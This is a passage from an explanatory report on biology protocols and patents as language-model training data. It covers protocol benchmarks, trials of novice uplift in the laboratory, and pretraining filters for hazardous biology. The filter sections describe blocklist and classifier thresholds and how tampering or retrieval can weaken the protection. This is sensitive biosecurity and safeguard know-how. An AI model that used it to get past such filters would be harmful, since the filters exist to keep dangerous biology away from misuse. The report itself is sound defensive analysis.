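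- The step-count score is cos(πd/2M), where d is the difference between the number of steps in the answer and in the published protocol, and M is 60% of the published number, rounded down. Wordy steps lower it.
- The content score gives one point if the actions are in the right order. It adds up to one point for the right objects and half a point for the right parameters, averaged over the matched steps.

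Suppose the published miniprep has ten steps. An answer that puts the final release of the DNA before the washes loses all the credit for order, which is at least 40% of the maximum reward. An answer that leaves out the second wash loses only about 4%, because the remaining steps are still in order. An answer with a wrong volume in one step loses at most 2%. A model trained on this reward therefore learns order much more strongly than quantities, though a missing wash or a wrong volume could spoil the experiment.

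Sun and colleagues tested the models on exercises made from another 400 protocols. The average in the table combines nine measures, four of which only compare wording. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Average | Matching number of steps | Strict order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 34.3 | 24.3 | 11.2 |
| Thoth | 52.1 | 53.0 | 25.5 |
| Thoth, rewarded only for similar text | 45.6 | 44.5 | 21.5 |
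| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 44.0 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.2 | 41.7 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 18.8 | 11.4 |

Training clearly helped, and Thoth narrowly beat much larger models. But GPT-5 scored below the small untrained model, so the scores probably don't rank models by biological knowledge. Sun and colleagues observe that reasoning models often wrote overly complicated protocols. The test measures how closely an answer resembles the published protocol, so a longer protocol can be sound and still score badly. Thoth, by contrast, was trained to produce that kind of text. Nobody carried out the generated protocols in a laboratory.

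Three other benchmarks, on biomedical research and general expert knowledge, provide better evidence of broader learning. Thoth scored an average of 10.9 points higher than Qwen3-8B on these tests without having trained on them, so some of what it learned from protocols carried over.

The exercises seem to have mattered more than the raw text. Skipping the first stage, which trained the model on raw protocol text, lowered results by only 1.44 points on average. A version trained on simple questions and answers about protocols averaged 29.9 on the four wording measures, no better than the untrained model's 30.6, while the full version reached 48.8.

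The experiment mainly shows that a model may need further training to apply what it has already learned about protocols. It doesn't show that protocols are of little use in an ordinary training corpus. Qwen3-8B had probably been trained on many public protocols before Sun and colleagues started, and their first stage adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which limits how much new material a model can absorb.

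BioProBench, which Liu and colleagues released in 2025, also pairs a corpus of protocols with a benchmark, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on scientists' requests. The BioProBench tasks include correcting errors and writing protocols. A shared corpus makes it easier to compare training methods, but developers have to keep the test protocols and their near-copies out of the training set. *BioAlchemy* (2026) makes its training exercises from biology papers and tests its models on some of the protocol questions that other developers use. Training one base model on both kinds of material would help show whether models learn anything from protocols that they don't learn from papers.

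### Tests of protocol knowledge

The early tests were easy by current standards. In 2023, O'Donoghue and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the start of a protocol and a list of possible actions, and asked for the next action. Both models got part of their score from the order of the list. GPT-4 chose correctly 70.6% of the time when the list roughly followed the order of the original protocol, but 57.0% when the researchers shuffled it. GPT-3.5 fell from 65.0% to 36.1%.

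The same researchers also ran one of the few laboratory tests of a protocol written by a model. They let GPT-4 search their collection and build new protocols from actions in existing ones. One was for growing *E. coli* overnight and freezing it in glycerol. A scientist followed it, and the thawed bacteria grew. This shows that a model can assemble a working method from parts of several documents, although it is a single success with a very common procedure, and GPT-4 could look up related protocols while writing.

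In ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 benchmark called LAB-Bench, models had to find the error in a faulty protocol. The questions were multiple choice and very difficult for the models of the time. Models have since come close to the maximum score, or passed human scores, on several parts of LAB-Bench. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced ProtocolQA with 125 harder questions, called ProtocolQA2. For these, an expert changes a detail of a protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model gets the altered protocol and a description of the bad result, and has to name the error without a list of options. The protocols are longer, and the model has to read some of them as PDFs. Across all of LABBench2, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the equivalent parts of LAB-Bench.

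In August 2026, Sivakumar and colleagues went further with BenchBench-Protocol, Benchling's test of how well models adapt published protocols. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Claude Opus 5 would score about 75% if it answered each question ten times and someone always picked its best answer. An experienced biologist might be able to do that, but a beginner probably couldn't tell which of ten plausible answers was best. The test allowed only one reply, which ruled out clarifying questions, such as which centrifuge the scientist had.

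In October the same company published *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), which asked AI systems to plan how to build 50 plasmids from a given stock of materials. A simulator carried out each plan, and any route that produced the right plasmid passed, so plans didn't have to match a reference text. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 27.0% of the time, and solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once in ten attempts. Many failed plans had the right overall design but included a step that wouldn't work with the materials at that point, such as using two short DNA primers that bind to each other. The researchers say a molecular biologist would ordinarily anticipate such mistakes. Each instruction may look normal on its own, so a model that has learned what protocols usually contain can still miss the conflict.

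### Memory and unpublished protocols

Many of these tests use public protocols, which a model may have trained on. Suppose an expert takes a miniprep protocol from protocols.io and changes the growth temperature from 37 °C to 4 °C. A model that has memorised the page can find the error because the number differs from the original, even if it hasn't learned that *E. coli* barely grows at 4 °C. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a score a poor guide to how well the model would handle an unfamiliar protocol.

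Memorisation can be useful in a model that assists with laboratory work. Someone who wants the standard growth temperature for *E. coli* doesn't care whether the model remembers it or works it out. The difference matters when a scientist has a new strain or an unpublished protocol, because a memorised value may then be wrong.

Removing near-duplicates only partly prevents overlap between training and test data. Sun and colleagues compared the titles of their protocols to keep similar ones from appearing in both sets. This can't remove any protocols that other companies had already used to train Qwen3-8B or GPT-4o. Comparing titles can also miss duplicates, because two laboratories may give the same miniprep very different titles.

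Unpublished protocols are a better safeguard, because a web crawler can't have collected them. ProtocolQA2 includes unpublished protocols contributed by experts, along with others from protocols.io and the methods sections of Cell Press journals. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench (2025) uses error scenarios written by experts, which are harder to answer from memory, especially if the underlying protocols have never been online. The 50 tasks in BenchBench-Cloning come from scientists' laboratory notebooks, and the AI systems had no web access during the test.

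Even an unpublished protocol usually contains familiar parts. A laboratory's private method for making a new enzyme may include an ordinary miniprep, which appears thousands of times in a model's training data. Comparing scores on the published and unpublished protocols in ProtocolQA2 would give a rough idea of how much memory contributes to a model's performance, provided the two groups were equally hard.

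### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some researchers doubt that high scores on these tests mean much for beginners, because written methods leave out what beginners most need. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write most test questions and use technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. They also suggest that demonstrations work better than text for teaching some skills, such as working without contaminating the sample or judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

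Others think tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than it used to be, because a model can combine many incomplete documents. The student's miniprep entry doesn't say to add ethanol to the washing solution, but the kit's handbook does, and a forum post by someone who forgot the step may mention it too. A model trained on all three can remind a beginner to add it. Unlike a printed protocol, the model can also answer questions during the experiment.

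The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this view in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its tests, models began to write feasible protocols for complex experiments in late 2024, and staff confirmed some of them in a laboratory. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 90% higher than human experts at troubleshooting. In one study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result covers only writing a protocol, not following one. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* also quotes the institute as saying that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no figures, so it is difficult to know how much the model contributed.

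The two sides disagree partly because they use "tacit" for different things. Some knowledge, like the reminder about ethanol, is missing from most protocols but appears somewhere, and models are well suited to finding and supplying it. Other knowledge, such as the feel of a sticky pellet, is hard to put into words. A model can still help if the beginner describes the problem or sends a photograph, but the beginner first has to notice that something looks wrong.

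The best evidence on which kind matters more comes from watching novices work.

### Novices in the laboratory

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never done this kind of work. Over three days, each person had to put a plasmid into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, the harmless protein from which the body makes insulin. The researchers supplied the plasmid, which they had already extracted with a miniprep kit. They randomly gave half of the participants ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet, and the other half only the internet.

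Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also stepped in when someone got stuck, so the results don't show what the participants could have done alone.

In early trials, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, and it kept telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The model may have been describing typical laboratory equipment rather than the machine in front of the user. ChatGPT o1 seemed to resolve this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

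The trial by Hong and colleagues was much larger and ran for 39 four-hour sessions. Very few people in either group finished the core tasks, but there were signs that models helped with single tasks. The clearest was in cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing in dishes), where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

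Both sides can cite these results. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without a model succeeded using only the internet. Either the task needs less tacit knowledge than experts thought, or people can learn much of that knowledge from videos.

Models helped less with molecular cloning, the task that included a miniprep. They often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than participants without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones. This looks more like a lack of accuracy than a lack of tacit knowledge, since choosing a DNA sequence takes no manual skill. Newer models should therefore do better, although they still make many planning mistakes on BenchBench-Cloning.

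Participants who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. Over the eight weeks, participants with access came to think the models were less helpful, while the others increasingly believed that a model would have helped them.

The trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, several times the actual rates. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

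Novices gain much more from models when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, contrasts this with the small gains in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and suggests that models may help more with digital analysis than with physical work. The two trials also differed in their tasks and participants, so they aren't cleanly comparable. Other evidence also points to a gap between written tests and bench work. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, before the laboratory trial began.

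None of these trials shows where the models' advice came from. A correct incubation time for a plate in ChatGPT o1's output might have come from a protocol, a textbook or many research papers in its training data, or from the web during the session.

### Training with and without a source

To find out whether a particular source matters, a developer would train two models the same way, except that one corpus includes the source and the other has the same amount of other text in its place. The developer would then test both models on laboratory questions, preferably from unpublished protocols, and repeat the training a few times because results vary from run to run.

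Sun and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind for protocols by skipping the first stage of Thoth's training. For patents, the closest experiments are by Kandpal and colleagues, who trained one small model on patents alone and another on a schedule that was heavy on patents at the start. Neither group compared otherwise identical models trained with and without patents on laboratory questions. LABBench2 includes 121 questions about patents, but these test whether a model can find the right patent and read it. Web search improves the scores considerably, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model learned from patents in training.

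A proper experiment would need a carefully chosen test. Patents supply only about 5% of the procedural biology in the middle estimate for the Common Pile, and most of their routine methods also appear in papers. Removing them might therefore change a general protocol score by a point or two at most. On a test with 125 questions, two models that each score around 50% could differ by up to 12 points by chance, depending on which questions were selected. Reducing that margin to two points would take roughly 4,800 questions, or fewer if the analysis compared the models question by question.

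Developers could get a clearer answer by asking about methods that appear only in patents, such as the hypothetical washing solution for minipreps. If the model trained on patents could give the solution's ethanol content and the other model couldn't, the first would have learned something from the patents. Developers should also ask that model to adapt the method to a larger sample, since it could have memorised the ethanol content. The same test would work for methods that appear only in Bio-protocol.

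Full training runs are expensive, but the first experiments could use small models. Their results may underestimate the effect, because larger models generally memorize more of the rare documents in their training data. Developers who filter hazardous biology out of a corpus already make a similar comparison, although they remove text by subject rather than by source.

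## What filters for hazardous biology do to patents and protocols

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models, most of them on text from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. They wanted to know whether this filtering would keep a model ignorant of the removed material, and what else the model would fail to learn. They describe their filter in enough detail to work out how it would probably treat a biotechnology patent or a miniprep protocol.

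### The two-stage filter

The filter first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To build the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on topics close to biological threats, then asked it whether each term was relevant to those threats on its own. A document with fewer than two of the listed terms goes into the corpus without further checks.

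A document with two or more blocklisted terms goes to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier gives it a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes it if the score is above 0.0105. The filter could therefore remove a document that the classifier rated 98% likely to be harmless.

A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, or about 35 million web pages. In the shorter final phase, which contained more science, the strict version removed 9.36% of documents and the two-stage version removed 4.96%. Most of the removed documents were scientific papers and web pages.

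The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter, used throughout training | Stand-in questions, options shown | Stand-in questions, options hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

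The classifier kept nearly half of the documents that the blocklist alone would have removed from the last stage, yet the models had about equally little hazardous knowledge. Filtering more text therefore doesn't always remove more hazardous knowledge.

The general scores hardly changed, but they are weak evidence about laboratory work. The tests covered exam subjects, common sense and reading, and none involved writing or correcting a protocol. A model could lose much of its skill with minipreps without any change in these scores.

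### False alarms

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect that many of the removals were mistakes. They printed a few random examples of what the two-stage version removed, including an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the Covid pandemic cut short, a report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

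Filtering mistakes on ordinary biology matter more for patents and protocols. On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents on hazardous topics, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were on those topics. These figures imply that it flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, which were mostly general biology papers or rewritten versions of them. A developer who applied the strict version to full biology papers could lose around half of the harmless ones.

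The terms help explain this. A printed sample of 100 includes T4 DNA ligase, an enzyme that joins pieces of DNA; Taq DNA polymerase, which copies DNA; a standard liquid for growing cells; and a common DNA extraction kit. These are everyday supplies in teaching and medical laboratories. The researchers kept a term if at least 40% of its appearances were in the papers on hazardous topics, so up to 60% could be in ordinary biology.

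### Why patents and protocols might fare differently

The published results don't show how the filter affected patents or protocols. The breakdown of sources for the last stage lists web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia, a question-and-answer site and several sets of exercises, but no separate patent or protocol collection. The web pages must have included some of both. The researchers withheld the removed documents as a precaution, so outsiders can't count the patents and protocols among them.

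Even the results for scientific papers may not apply to methods. The papers in the last stage averaged only about 370 tokens each, so most were probably abstracts without methods.

Length is one reason to expect different results. If listed terms occur at random at a fixed rate, the expected number in a document, λ, is that rate times the document's length. The chance that the document contains two or more is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ). The table uses a made-up rate of 0.2 listed terms per 1,000 words for every document.

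| Document | Words | Expected terms | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short protocol or patent background | 500 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| Research paper | 5,000 | 1 | 26% |
| Typical patent | 10,000 | 2 | 59% |
| Long patent | 20,000 | 4 | 91% |

A typical patent is therefore more than a hundred times as likely as a short protocol to reach the classifier, or to be removed under the strict version of the filter, even though its wording is no more alarming. The patent's background section would usually pass if it were filtered on its own.

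Blocklisted terms don't occur at random in real patents, so the 59% figure is not a forecast. A patent on a door hinge probably contains none of them, while a patent on a vaccine may contain hundreds. If the program counts only distinct terms, repeating a term doesn't affect the result, but listing many alternatives does. If the laundry-enzyme patent names dozens of possible host cells, each name is another chance to match the blocklist.

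One remedy is to count terms per thousand words instead of per document. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, tested a measure of this kind as one of six ways to detect hazardous text. But this measure can flag short documents too easily. With a limit of one term per 1,000 words, a single listed term is enough to flag a 500-word protocol. At the rate assumed in the table, about 10% of such protocols would contain one, while almost no 10,000-word patent would reach the limit.

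The classifier also gives long documents more chances to be removed by mistake. It can read about 8,000 tokens at a time, so the researchers split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored too high. An average patent fills two chunks and a long one about four. If each chunk had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the filter would wrongly remove 5% of short documents, 10% of average patents and 19% of long ones.

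Patents are also written in a style that the classifier may not handle well. O'Brien and colleagues trained it mostly on scientific papers. To add variety, they had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, articles and exams, and they included about 75,000 web pages, but they didn't add a set of patents or protocols. Phrases such as "in a preferred embodiment" could raise or lower a patent's score.

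Chen and colleagues first tested their classifiers on artificial documents, which a language model produced by answering exam questions. The classifier that did best on those documents made the filter worse when added to the pipeline, and the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of hazardous topics than one trained without any filter. The researchers suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A classifier that works well on papers could fail on patents for the same reason.

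Protocols raise a different difficulty because a general technique has many uses and its description often mentions none of them. The student's miniprep entry on protocols.io consists mostly of volumes, spins and the names of a kit's solutions, so it would probably pass the blocklist. If the student added a section on pasting a new gene into the plasmid, which is no more dangerous than the rest, the entry would mention both the ligase and the polymerase, and the strict version would remove it.

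If listed terms appear at an average rate of four per 1,000 words, which is plausible for text full of reagent names, a 500-word protocol has a 59% chance of being flagged under the random model, the same as the typical patent in the table.

Researchers could replace most of this reasoning with measurements. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtering code, so someone could run the same kind of filter on a few thousand harmless patents and protocols and have biologists check what it removes. The results would also give a developer the labelled examples needed to retrain the classifier.

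### Sources, classes, sections or documents

For a developer who doesn't trust a general filter with this material, the simplest alternative is to leave out whole sources, such as all patents or all of protocols.io. This needs no classifier and is easy to explain, but it is very wasteful. If about 6% of patents concern biotechnology or medicines, at least 94% of the patents removed would have nothing to do with the hazard.

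Dropping patents by classification code wastes much less. Bulk files include the codes, so filtering takes minutes. But a code describes the kind of invention, not how dangerous it is. Dropping everything under C12N, the code that includes genetic engineering, would remove the patent on a better washing solution for minipreps, along with patents on thousands of industrial enzymes. It could also miss biology that an applicant filed under another heading. A specialist could select a few of the codes' much finer subdivisions, though the choice would need regular review as the technology changed.

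A developer could instead keep only the background section of each patent, as Gao and colleagues did for The Pile, which would remove almost all the procedures. Applying this rule to every patent would also remove harmless recipes for paint and glue, so a developer could limit it to certain classification codes.

Protocols can't be divided in this way because nearly the whole document is procedure.

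The remaining option is to score the text itself, by document or by passage. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. They trained one set of models on text without the documents that a classifier had labelled medical. For another set, they removed only the medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document.

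For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing passages did less damage to biology knowledge than removing whole documents. After passage filtering, the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Passage filtering still slightly reduced scores on biology questions. Filtering for hazardous biology could do more damage to knowledge of protocols, because they are even closer to hazardous biology than biology exams are to medicine.

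This is the closest existing test of removing only part of a patent, and its result supports the idea. A filter could remove one paragraph from a long patent and keep the washing-solution example. A classifier would also select the passage based on its content, whereas the background-only rule deletes every example, hazardous or not.

Passage filtering can remove individual steps from a method, however. If the classifier wrongly flags one step of a cloning protocol as hazardous, the model trains only on the steps around it and may learn an incomplete procedure, which is arguably worse than learning none. A developer could avoid this by keeping or removing each numbered example as a whole.

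The table shows how each choice would probably treat three of the harmless documents described earlier.

| Choice | Washing-solution patent | Laundry-enzyme patent | Student's miniprep entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop patents and protocol sites | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Drop patents with C12N as the main code | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Keep only patent backgrounds | Example lost | Examples lost | Kept |
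| Blocklist alone | At risk because of its length | At risk because of its length | Probably kept |
| Blocklist and classifier | Depends on how the classifier handles patents | Depends on how the classifier handles patents | Probably kept |
| Score each passage | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Probably kept |

The computation required is no longer a good reason to choose one of the cruder methods. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and running their two-stage filter took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Labelling is the harder part. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in the classifier's error rate made filtering much less effective. They also found that labelling whole sentences worked almost as well as labelling individual words, so biologists could label a sample of patents fairly quickly.

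Classification codes would still help a developer decide which patents to check most closely. The developer could apply a strict score threshold to patents in a few narrow classes and a lenient one to the rest.

### The loss to biology and the likely benefit

Supporters of filtering can point out that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models with safeguards added after training. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because the developer can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them.

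Few people ask a chatbot for advanced virology, so most users would never notice if it were missing. Scientists who do need it could use a separate model. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model, then train that model on the missing material to make a complete version for trusted users. Filtering would also remove little text, at least by volume, because patents and dedicated protocols supply only about 8% of the procedural biology in the middle estimate for the Common Pile.

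That last argument is also a reason not to filter these sources, because a model trained without them would still learn most routine techniques from papers and would mainly miss methods that appear nowhere else. A few of those might be hazardous, but the great majority would be things like an improved washing solution or a way to grow an unusual moss. The same generic techniques are used to make vaccines and diagnose disease, and a small laboratory that relies on a free open-weight model may have no trusted-user version available.

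The benefit of filtering is also uncertain because the tests measure a model's knowledge of facts, and that knowledge gave novices little measurable help in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Removing facts might therefore lower a model's score more than it reduces any danger, although newer models may be more useful in the laboratory.

The protection from filtering doesn't always last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins weakened the models on viral proteins and barely affected them on others, and the effect grew with model size. But the protection didn't hold up against someone with modest resources and access to suitable data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that actively suppressing a subject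 during training gave more lasting protection than filtering alone. They tested this on medicine, as Rathi and Radford did, so the result may not carry over to laboratory procedures.

On this evidence, dropping all patents or protocols is hard to justify. It would certainly remove harmless material, and it would probably reduce risk only a little because so many of the methods remain in papers. Removing clearly hazardous passages or documents from every source is easier to justify, using a classifier tested on patents and protocols as well as papers.

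### When the model can look it up

Filtering changes what a model remembers, but the model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A safeguard added after training made models worse at using such text, but no combination of safeguards they tested was fully reliable.

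The test was easy because each answer was in a short passage. It doesn't show that a filtered model could follow a 20-page protocol, adapt it to another laboratory or identify a missing step. Those tasks depend on background knowledge, and filtering may have removed some of it.

AI agents now routinely look up methods. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory in which language models plan experiments such as growing retinal tissue from mouse stem cells. To write a protocol, the system searches protocols.io, PubMed, Semantic Scholar and official technical resources. It chooses one main source, extracts the materials, steps and timing, and links each step of the new protocol to the original. A program then checks that the new protocol keeps the original's numbers and step order.

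Qiu and colleagues compared BioMARS with a simpler retrieval system on 47 tasks, using four different language models. Experts scored the BioMARS protocols between 14.5% and 20.9% higher, mostly because the protocols kept more of the source's details. The system gave the models the text of the protocol, so they didn't need to have memorised it.

Some general knowledge was still necessary. One source gave only the instruction "Medium is changed every other day". The system had to turn this into separate robot actions for removing the old liquid, adding the new liquid and returning the dish to the incubator. One of the models chose the wrong liquid.

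Retrieval reduces both the usefulness a model loses through filtering and the protection that filtering provides. A model trained without protocols.io can still help a student with a miniprep if it can open the entry through the site's connector for agents. Search could likewise let it find hazardous methods removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that such a model may add little to what the user could do alone, because the user could run the same search. This is true of finding a document, but a beginner may need more help understanding it.

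When a model can search, protection depends more on what the database contains, who can use it and what happens to the output. Protocols.io already screens new entries for health risks. A company that runs its own model can watch for dangerous requests and, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, limit sensitive databases to users it trusts. BioMARS requires a person to approve every protocol before the laboratory uses it.

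The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models, because the company can't monitor what they do after release. For models that run only on a company's servers, one could reasonably object that a company able to control what its model does with retrieved text can also control what it does with remembered text, and so has little need to filter. Combining filtering with those controls may still be safer than using either alone, because both are imperfect.

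### What developers say they filter

Developers say they filter hazardous biology, but they rarely explain how. When OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, it said it had filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In the same article, Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data and attributes this to competition and worries about copyright.

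Chen and colleagues published experimental results from Anthropic in the same month. At their chosen filtering threshold, a model's accuracy on questions about weapons-related science fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. They don't say that any released Claude model used the filter.

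In 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers use at least basic filtering for safety. Maiwald and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples. They also describe two specialised biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, whose developers left large sets of viral genomes or proteins out of the training data. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

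Outsiders can't easily check such a justification. O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements from several leading developers in 2025 and found that none explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how well the filter worked. A developer that says it filtered out "biosecurity knowledge" could have removed a few thousand documents or every patent that mentions a virus.

Developers could disclose more about their filtering without helping anyone misuse the material. For example, they could publish a table of source sizes before and after filtering, as Kandpal and colleagues did for the Common Pile. The table would show how many patents and protocols a hazardous-biology filter had removed, without identifying them or revealing the blocklist's terms.
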